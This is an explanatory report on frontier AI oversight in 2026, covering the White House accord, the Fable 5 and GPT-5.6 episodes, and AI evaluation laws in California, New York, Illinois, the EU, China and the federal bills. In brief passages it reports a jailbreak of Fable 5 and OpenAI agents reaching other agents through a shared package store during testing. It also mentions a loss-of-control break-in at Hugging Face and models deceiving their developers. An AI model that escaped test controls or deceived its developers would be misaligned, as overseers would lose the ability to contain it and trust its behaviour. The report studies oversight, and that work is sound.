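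Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model for review, and he called the process "productive". He did not say in that comment what officials tested, what they found or whether OpenAI changed anything. Customers can't tell a model that officials examined from one that its developer never submitted. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, asked the White House to release the framework, and the administration later refused to give key documents to another group that had sued for them.

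As with the classified threshold, officials could keep the test details secret but publish the procedure, including which office receives a model, how long officials take to reply and whether a developer can respond to their findings.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump and six executives signed the accord on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that several others attended the meeting but did not sign, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Microsoft's missing signature is notable because the company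 had agreed in May to let the government's testing centre examine its models.

The one-page text describes four layers of controls and audits. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met officials and agreed on the first ones. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Layer | What the company promises | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
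| Controls | To monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to stop them from breaking into systems | Road map by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | To have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing |
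| Board committee | To have independent directors oversee the other layers and receive their reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

These dates make the accord easier to check than the White House promises of 2023, since a company either has an auditor on 1 January or doesn't. The quality of the work is much harder to check. The minimum standards are internal, so each company can write its own. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. A company could meet the deadline by hiring a firm and giving it two weeks with the public version of one model. The board committee might meet before the auditor has found anything, because only a month separates the two deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the official statement that companies "will aim" to hold that meeting, which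 is weaker than a promise.

The accord also treats auditors and evaluators as interchangeable, but an auditor usually checks whether a company follows its own controls, while an evaluator tests what a model can do. Suppose a company's control is to shut down any test in which a model contacts an outside server. An auditor could confirm that the shutdown works every time, but it might take an evaluator to discover that the model can reach other agents through a shared package store, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

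The structure resembles the way American public companies check their accounts. Managers test the company's financial controls, an outside firm audits them, and a committee of independent directors oversees both. Congress wrote much of this into the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after the collapse of Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned more from Enron for consulting than for auditing in 2000. The act limited the other services an auditor can sell to its client, created a board to inspect auditors, and required large companies to publish the auditor's opinion of their controls. The accord has none of these protections. Officials and the public may never see an auditor's report, and a company that dislikes its auditor can hire another.

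There are no penalties for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Ordinary law might still apply in some cases, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. The commission has treated broken privacy promises as deception, so a company that advertised an audit it never had would face some legal risk. This gives companies a reason to describe their audits vaguely.

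The supporters' best argument is that companies adopted the accord quickly and can improve it. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text allows for the measures to become law. Zuckerberg called it a starting point for the industry.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which negotiated the dates, on 4 October. Its members are senior officials from several agencies, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the Force will consult companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027, the day after the last of the accord's current deadlines. Trump has also said that he is considering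 a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety.

### A self-regulatory body under official supervision

The Force has received a suggestion to create a self-regulatory organisation, which would give the industry's promises more weight. An industry runs and pays for such a body, and a government agency supervises it. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees the brokerage firms that trade securities for the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA.

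FINRA writes rules for its members, and the SEC has to approve most of them after inviting public comment. FINRA's staff inspect firms and can demand records and testimony. If they find a violation, a panel hears the case and can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. FINRA publishes its disciplinary actions.

For frontier AI, such a body could set a common testing protocol, accredit evaluators and inspect laboratories. It could use members' fees to pay higher salaries than a government agency can, and it could change its rules faster than Congress changes a law. Companies might speak more freely to a body that understands their work. Government supervision would also address part of the antitrust problem. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the New York Stock Exchange's rules on commissions,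 because Congress had given the SEC the job of supervising them. Those rules fixed the prices that brokers charged, so the case is a warning that supervision can protect anticompetitive rules.

FINRA's power depends on a law. When Congress first authorised such bodies in 1938, membership was optional, but members could give each other discounts and refuse them to outsiders. In 1983 Congress required nearly all firms that deal with the public to join, so an expelled firm can no longer do business with ordinary investors. Without a similar law, an AI body could expel a company, but the company could continue operating as before. The government could instead make membership attractive, for example by giving members early warning of threats or preferring them for federal contracts. Compulsory membership would be close to a licensing system, although the industry would do much of the work.

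A supervised industry body can also put its members' interests ahead of the public's. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which cost investors money by keeping the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. In 1996 the SEC concluded that FINRA's predecessor, which ran the market, had not properly enforced its rules against the dealers. The dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits. Christie and Schultz could find the pattern because the price quotes were public, but outside researchers would have no such data on AI companies' internal tests.

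The risk of capture would probably be greater in AI, because FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and the accord has six signatories. Each company would supply a large share of the body's budget and help judge its direct rivals. A board with a majority of outsiders would reduce this risk, but they would still depend on staff from a small pool of experts, many of whom used to work for the same companies.

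A self-regulator can have influence without legal powers if its members depend on one another's conduct. American nuclear plant operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, because they feared that another accident anywhere would damage them all. Its inspectors rate each plant and share the ratings privately with operators' chief executives, and the industry's insurer takes the ratings into account. But the federal nuclear regulator also licenses every plant and keeps its own inspectors there, so this example doesn't show that private ratings are enough on their own.

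The Constitution also limits how much government power a private body can exercise without supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because such an expulsion was probably unconstitutional. An AI body that could impose serious sanctions would need an agency with enough technical staff to review its decisions. CAISI is the obvious candidate, but it is short of money.

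### Two cases from the summer of 2026

Two episodes in June and July 2026 tested how voluntary the government's requests were. Both happened before officials had finished the framework for review under the order, so they show how the administration acted without a settled procedure.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to selected partners. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak in Fable 5. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials, and that officials spent hours on the morning of 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. In the early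 afternoon, the officials gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline.

Anthropic did not withdraw the models. Shortly after 5pm, it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use them. The rule applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10pm.

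The controls lasted 18 days. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the administration lifted them on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, 19 days after losing it. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, confirmed the shutdown and return. More than 100 American companies and agencies had regained Mythos 5 a few days earlier.

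On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved partners. It called this the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. OpenAI released a preview to about 20 companies the next day. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each company, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* said only that OpenAI had shared their participation with the government. The public release followed on 9 July, the date given in Holmberg's (2026) *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*.

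| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What officials did | Asked for withdrawal, then imposed export controls | Asked for a limited release |
| Stage | Three days after release | Before release |
| The company's response | Refused the request but obeyed the order | Agreed, but objected publicly |
| Loss or delay of public access | 19 days | 13 days |
| Tests by the government's centre | Old and new safeguards | The model, with OpenAI's staff on hand |

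Accounts of the second case conflict. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI a green light after testing, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

### Whether a company can refuse

A company can legally refuse a review under the order. Anthropic also refused an informal request, but the export controls followed within hours. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said the government acted reluctantly after Amodei declined to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. The order's bar on licensing did not protect Anthropic, because Lutnick relied on export law.

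Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau that enforces export controls, linked the two powers at a congressional hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that when asked whether the government could get the next company to come forward, he replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they do not follow the order's procedure. This is the strongest evidence that the review is less voluntary than its text suggests. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, concluded that orders backed by criminal penalties had made the voluntary framework coercive in practice. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* went further, calling the directive the mandatory preclearance that the order had ruled out.

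A company doesn't have to think a shutdown is likely to find refusal unattractive. Suppose it can accept a delay of d days, or refuse and face a probability p of a shutdown lasting s days. If a day of shutdown costs k times as much as a day of delay, accepting the delay is cheaper when:

p > d / (k × s)

GPT-5.6's restricted release lasted 13 days and the Fable 5 shutdown lasted 19. If each costs the same per day, a company should agree to the delay only if it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above 68%. But a shutdown takes a product away from paying customers, so it probably costs more per day. If it costs three times as much, the threshold falls to 23%. This calculation leaves out other pressures, such as federal contracts and, in Anthropic's case, a planned stock market listing.

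American courts have dealt with a similar question in free speech cases. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had sent booksellers "advice" about objectionable books and mentioned possible prosecution. In 2024 it held in a case about the National Rifle Association that an official may try to persuade a company but may not coerce it with threats in order to punish or suppress speech. The test is whether people could reasonably understand the official's words as a threat. By that test, Kessler's remark sounds like a threat. Whether the request to OpenAI was one depends on how the company understood it, since it came two weeks after the action against Anthropic. Courts have not settled how far the Constitution protects access to an AI model as speech, so these cases are more useful for clarifying what "voluntary" means than for predicting a ruling.

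There is no public example of a company declining the order's own review, so the consequences of doing so are unknown. Anthropic refused to withdraw a model it had already released, which is different from declining a review beforehand, and it had given the government and UK AISI time to test Fable 5's safeguards.

The legal power behind the requests is also uncertain. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the use of export law was plausible. Export rules cover technical information as well as goods, and officials can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter. But customers who use Fable 5 online never receive its weights, and the rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that members doubted existing law was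 enough. A Harvard Law Review essay adds that the letter targeted the models rather than particular dangerous answers. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

The two sides settled by negotiation, which left the question open. A company with a strong legal case might still give in, because a lawsuit could take longer than the shutdown.

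### Speed against deadlines, reasons and appeal

The administration's first argument for informal methods is speed. Jassy called Bessent on a Thursday and the models were offline by Friday night, whereas an ordinary regulation would have taken months. Informal methods are also flexible, since officials could release Mythos 5 to selected organisations first and lift the remaining controls once Anthropic had improved its safeguards. An official told Axios that other companies' models were less dangerous than Mythos, so the government could leave them alone. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

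Supporters can also point to the results. Anthropic added a filter that, by its account, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, joint research with computing power provided, and work on a shared industry standard. Officials got wider cooperation in under three weeks than months of talks had produced in 2023. But the filter also blocks more harmless requests, and Anthropic made these promises just after the government had shut down its main product.

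Critics dispute whether there was an emergency. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including three from other developers, and found that all of them could produce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who said the researchers had asked questions any defender might ask. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, and its tests don't fully answer the administration, because Mythos can do more than those models and a jailbreak that unlocked more of its abilities would matter more. The dispute was about how much this jailbreak unlocked. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

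Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks and that such work happens at the testing centre. Earlier reporting suggests the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision, and Anthropic says the centre's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Without a published explanation, outsiders can't tell whether officials had evidence that the centre lacked or whether they overrode its view.

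Selective treatment adds to the suspicion. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic over the use of its models in war and surveillance. Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that the government now makes major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. The Cato Institute, which usually favours less regulation, also wants Congress to set a framework. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the process to be set out in law, transparent and based on technical facts.

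A requirement to give reasons would cost the least speed. Officials could have told Anthropic's cleared staff which behaviour worried them in the same afternoon that they sent the letter. A common scale for jailbreaks would make such reasons easier to write and compare. Anthropic has proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, which scores four things:

- how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools
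- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone can turn it into an attack
- how easily others can find it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first of these because weaker models did the same things. The companies' interests will shape the scale, so the government would need to check it before relying on it.

Officials have no deadline for telling a developer whether its model qualifies for review, and OpenAI accepted the restrictions on GPT-5.6 without knowing exactly when they would end. The company said that such a process should not become the long-term default. Fixed deadlines would let companies plan, but they could also push testers to finish before they had drawn out a model's full ability.

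Appeal is the weakest part of the current arrangement. The export control law exempts most of the bureau's decisions from ordinary court review, so a company's main options are an appeal to Kessler, who heads the same bureau, and constitutional claims in court. Appeals can be slow, and some of the evidence may be secret. But federal judges already hear cases involving classified material, and the government could let a company's lawyers see the evidence if they have security clearances.

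Congress could keep the power to act within hours but add a time limit, like the one on temporary restraining orders in federal court. A judge can issue such an order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause. Under the same rule, the order against Anthropic would have lapsed on 26 June unless officials had justified an extension to someone outside the Commerce Department. On that day the government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5, and it lifted the controls four days later.

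## Evaluation duties written into law

Several governments have written duties about testing AI models into law. The mildest laws require a company to publish how it tests its models. Stricter ones require it to hire an auditor or run particular kinds of test, and the strictest require official approval before release. Such duties are still unusual. In the World Internet Conference's study of 24 countries, most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in evaluation, verification and accountability.

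A law that requires evaluations has to define adequate testing. It can set a measure, such as a pass rate on a set of questions, require a process, such as writing a testing plan and following it, or leave the matter to a regulator's judgement. With a measure, companies know exactly what to do, but the measure becomes useless when models master the test. A process can outlast any single test, but a company may faithfully follow a poor plan. A regulator's judgement adapts best, but companies can't easily predict it, and its quality depends on the officials who exercise it.

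### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models above a compute threshold and earn more than $500 million a year. Each must publish a framework explaining which capability thresholds it uses, how it tests models against them and how it involves outside evaluators. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. Companies report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general enforces civil penalties, according to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

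SB 53 requires a process but doesn't specify benchmarks, so a company can replace an outdated test without waiting for the legislature. It can also choose easy tests. A company that violates its own published framework breaks the law, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, examines how California should carry out SB 53. It describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while the state gains some power to check them. The report finds that important choices were still open a year after the law passed, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also concludes that California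 needs more capacity to evaluate models, fuller reporting of serious incidents and a response to AI that automates AI research.

These recommendations address how to make the law work, not whether it has made any model safer. One member of the report's writing group now works at Anthropic, another works at the state office that receives the incident reports, and one of the report's advisers is at OpenAI.

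The worry about incident reports has a basis in the law's wording, which counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. No injuries have been reported from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI might still have had to report it under a separate clause about models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that an early federal draft, unlike the state laws, did not require actual harm.

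New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. Companies must still report incidents faster in New York, within 72 hours rather than California's usual 15 days.

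*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The state laws are therefore a weak test of whether legal duties change what companies do, because many companies were already doing most of what the laws require.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to a summary by the lawyer Jonathan Tam. Connecticut's law is narrower and covers internal channels for reporting risks and protection for whistleblowers.

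A compliance audit checks whether a company followed its own framework. This would deter companies from quietly skipping tests they had promised to run, which disclosure alone might not reveal. But a company can comply fully even if its tests no longer distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. The audit is also yearly, while the leading companies release several models a year, so it will mostly examine a company's general practices rather than each model before release. Illinois could reduce the first problem by having auditors report which tests all recent models have passed or all have failed, since those tests no longer provide much information.

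### The duty to test in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The law defines this class of models partly by compute, and the European Commission can extend it to other models. Providers must also have testers attack the models to find weaknesses, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

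The tests that count as "state of the art" can change without an amendment to the law, so a provider that relied on an easy hacking benchmark from 2024 would probably fall short in 2026. The drawback is that there is no official list of these tests, so a provider and the EU AI Office can reasonably disagree about which ones qualify.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives the duty more content. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply, and other companies have to show it some other way. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter covers four risks:

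- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive hacking
- loss of human control
- harmful manipulation of people

The code asks companies to draw out as much of a model's ability as a realistic misuser could, and to give evaluators enough time, such as 20 working days. UK AISI's hardest network test could take up more than half of that period if its ten attempts ran one after another. Signatories also have to bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They send the AI Office a report on the model around the time of release but don't have to wait for a reply.

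The AI Office can also test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model and its source code. It may do this to investigate a systemic risk, or if a provider's answers to formal requests are not enough to judge compliance. If it finds a serious problem, the Commission can require the provider to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

Enforcement began in August 2026, after a year of cooperation. Since then, the publicly known uses of these powers have been requests for information, including requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the AI Office would have legal grounds to run its own tests for the first time. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, so it could probably run only a few tests at a time.

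### Approval in China

China requires companies to pass an official check before release, mainly to control what a model says. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. This procedure is formally a registration but works like a licence. The company first runs the tests itself or hires someone to run them. Provincial and national internet regulators then review the results and put their own questions to the model.

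China's system specifies which measures to use. Under a 2024 technical standard, which a 2025 national standard builds on, companies should keep at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. At least 90% of the model's answers to a random sample of 1,000 questions must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a model that refuses everything from passing.

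A fixed pass mark is easy to understand, but a model that should fail can reach it by luck. Suppose the pass mark is 90% and 89% of a model's answers are acceptable overall. The model has about a one-in-six chance of passing on a sample of 1,000 questions. If the company draws five samples and reports the best, that chance rises to about 60%. Regulators partly guard against this by using their own questions.

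Because test questions become less useful over time, the standard recommends that companies update their question banks at least once a month. Changing the questions while keeping the same pass mark is a practical way to maintain a numerical rule. This works for censorship because officials can always write new sensitive questions, but tests of whether a model can take over a corporate network are far more expensive to renew.

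Officials also learn little about dangerous capabilities from the assessment. A model that is excellent at hacking could pass, and the rules don't cover a model that a company uses only internally. But China's regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, which shows that a government can check many AI products before release when the checks take few resources.

### Three federal bills in the United States

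Congress has passed no comparable law, but it had three substantial proposals by early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
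|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Status | Introduced in July, revised in November | Announced 3 December | Discussion draft, 2 December |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Against what standard | No binding federal safety standard | The regulator's conditions for approval | Safety standards that the government sets |
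| Who can block a release | The commerce secretary, in an emergency | The regulator, by refusing approval | The commerce secretary |
| What the bill mainly relies on | Process | Judgement | Judgement, through federal standards |

The FRONTIER Act deals most directly with tests becoming outdated. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) requires an organisation that wants to verify developers' work to apply for a licence with a plan that lists its benchmarks and methods and explains how it will keep them up to date. The regulator must revoke the licence if technology makes those methods obsolete. A verifier can also lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

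This gives verifiers a reason to retire old benchmarks, which neither SB 53 nor a compliance audit does. It also encourages them to list every conceivable weakness, because having warned of a problem protects their licence. Under the standard they apply, catastrophic risk is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it. Capability evaluations can't measure those benefits, so two competent verifiers could get the same scores for the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

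The July text also divides developers by size, based on revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A company with $2 billion in revenue and $4 billion in AI spending would have to publish a framework and hire an independent compliance auditor every year. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would be subject to the licensed verifiers. The regulator could raise these limits and the compute threshold but could not lower them, so Congress would have to pass a new law to cover dangerous models that are cheaper to build.

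Trahan has since changed the bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the earlier version would have replaced the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. The new version would leave stronger state laws alone. It would also add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's original Republican co-author, had not signed on to the changes.

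Schiff's MONITOR Act is a licensing bill that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. He told a technology conference in October that voluntary safeguards fail because a company that puts safety first risks falling behind its rivals, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Hashim and colleagues say his bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's present approach. The White House denies that companies need its permission, so a statute would at least make clear whether they do.

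The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three in which the government does the testing itself, both before release and before a company uses a model internally. It would also let the American testing centre limit how fast a company's models may improve and require a set level of human oversight of AI research. Violations would bring civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Developers would be liable for unintended things their models do to third parties.

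Most of the bill would take effect after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. UK AISI estimated in 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models can handle was doubling every eight months. At that rate, it would grow almost fivefold before the first routine inspection. Standards written on the day the bill passed would be badly out of date by then, so the regulator would have to keep revising them in the meantime.

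Democrats, who wrote most of these bills, will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear agreement on which ideas should go into a final law, or on whether that law should override state rules. President Trump, who can veto any bill, has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

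### A developer's outline for legislation

Anthropic is among those pressing for stricter rules, which it would have to follow itself. In June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Trump's order should go further and require tests for cyber and biological risks, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

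Anthropic then wrote a bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer. The department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Requiring a judge's approval would give companies the independent check that the 2026 export controls lacked. But the government would find it hard to prove a near-term risk of catastrophe with a test score.

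*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five principles for a law. Companies would assess risks before training a model, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build better ones. The government could block training or use if a model's abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

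Amodei also wants to let states pass stricter laws and to keep companies liable for harm even if they follow the rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the essay. His position on state law differs from the draft bill, which would have overridden some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

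The waiting period would be the easiest of the five principles to keep working as tests become less useful, because officials only have to decide which models it covers and count the days. The fifth would be the hardest because it needs comparable measures of ability and safety. If every new model gets full marks on the ability test, officials can't tell whether abilities are still growing, and the rule either applies to everyone or becomes meaningless.

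Anthropic plans to try a voluntary wait of 14 days, much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. One possible explanation is self-interest, since a wait that binds every company would put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than one it observes alone. Schiff makes the same argument for legislation, so it doesn't count against the proposal. But a company that helps write a rule can shape it to fit its own practices.

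The outline has critics on both sides. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative *National Review*, Terry (2026) wrote that Amodei's proposals had been received coldly outside Anthropic. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Rep. Greg Casar replied that slowing down is not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei rejects a ban because he thinks it is unworkable and would let authoritarian states get ahead.

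### Cost, obsolete rules and understaffed agencies

Opponents of these duties say that small developers can't afford them. The usual reply is to exempt small developers, which most of the laws and bills do through thresholds for revenue, spending or compute. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte said that tying the July FRONTIER Act to large AI budgets would let smaller innovators keep building. These exemptions answer most of the objection about direct costs, but they leave out any cheap model that turns out to be dangerous.

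Large companies complain more about having to follow many different state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an industry estimate that a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which the group assumes would come from faster AI adoption under a single standard. The estimate covers all kinds of state AI laws, so it is of very little use for estimating the cost of testing a few frontier models. A federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws in place would not give companies the single rulebook they want.

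The second objection is that a law will lock in today's poor tests. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, made this argument in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. He proposes a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. Competition could produce better tests, but if developers choose and pay their verifiers, it could also reward the most lenient verifiers. The objection is strong against laws that name a benchmark, but none of the American or European laws described here does, and the Chinese standard calls for companies to renew the questions. A bigger danger for process-based laws is that nobody is required to detect when a company's tests stop working. The licence rule in the July FRONTIER Act is the best answer so far, though it has never been tried.

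The third objection is about staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), reviewing a proposed federal framework, argued that a pre-release check binds companies only to the extent that the American testing centre has the people and tools to keep up with new models. If the centre is slow, either safe products are delayed or officials approve dangerous ones. Private verifiers would take over some of the work, but the government would still need experts to judge their methods.

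The institute also suggested that, with only about five frontier laboratories, the government might test faster and more independently than a new private industry could. The small scale makes this plausible. If each laboratory needed ten government evaluators, at $400,000 a year each including overheads, the total would be $20 million a year, twice the testing centre's present budget, plus computing costs. Hiring 50 suitable people would probably be harder than finding the money.

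Liability for severe harm depends less on the regulator's staff, because injured people can sue whether or not officials tested the model. The institute saw liability as the backstop that would give the other duties consequences, but thought that turning the principle into a workable legal standard would be the hardest part. Courts also act after the damage is done, and a large enough disaster could cost more than any developer can pay.
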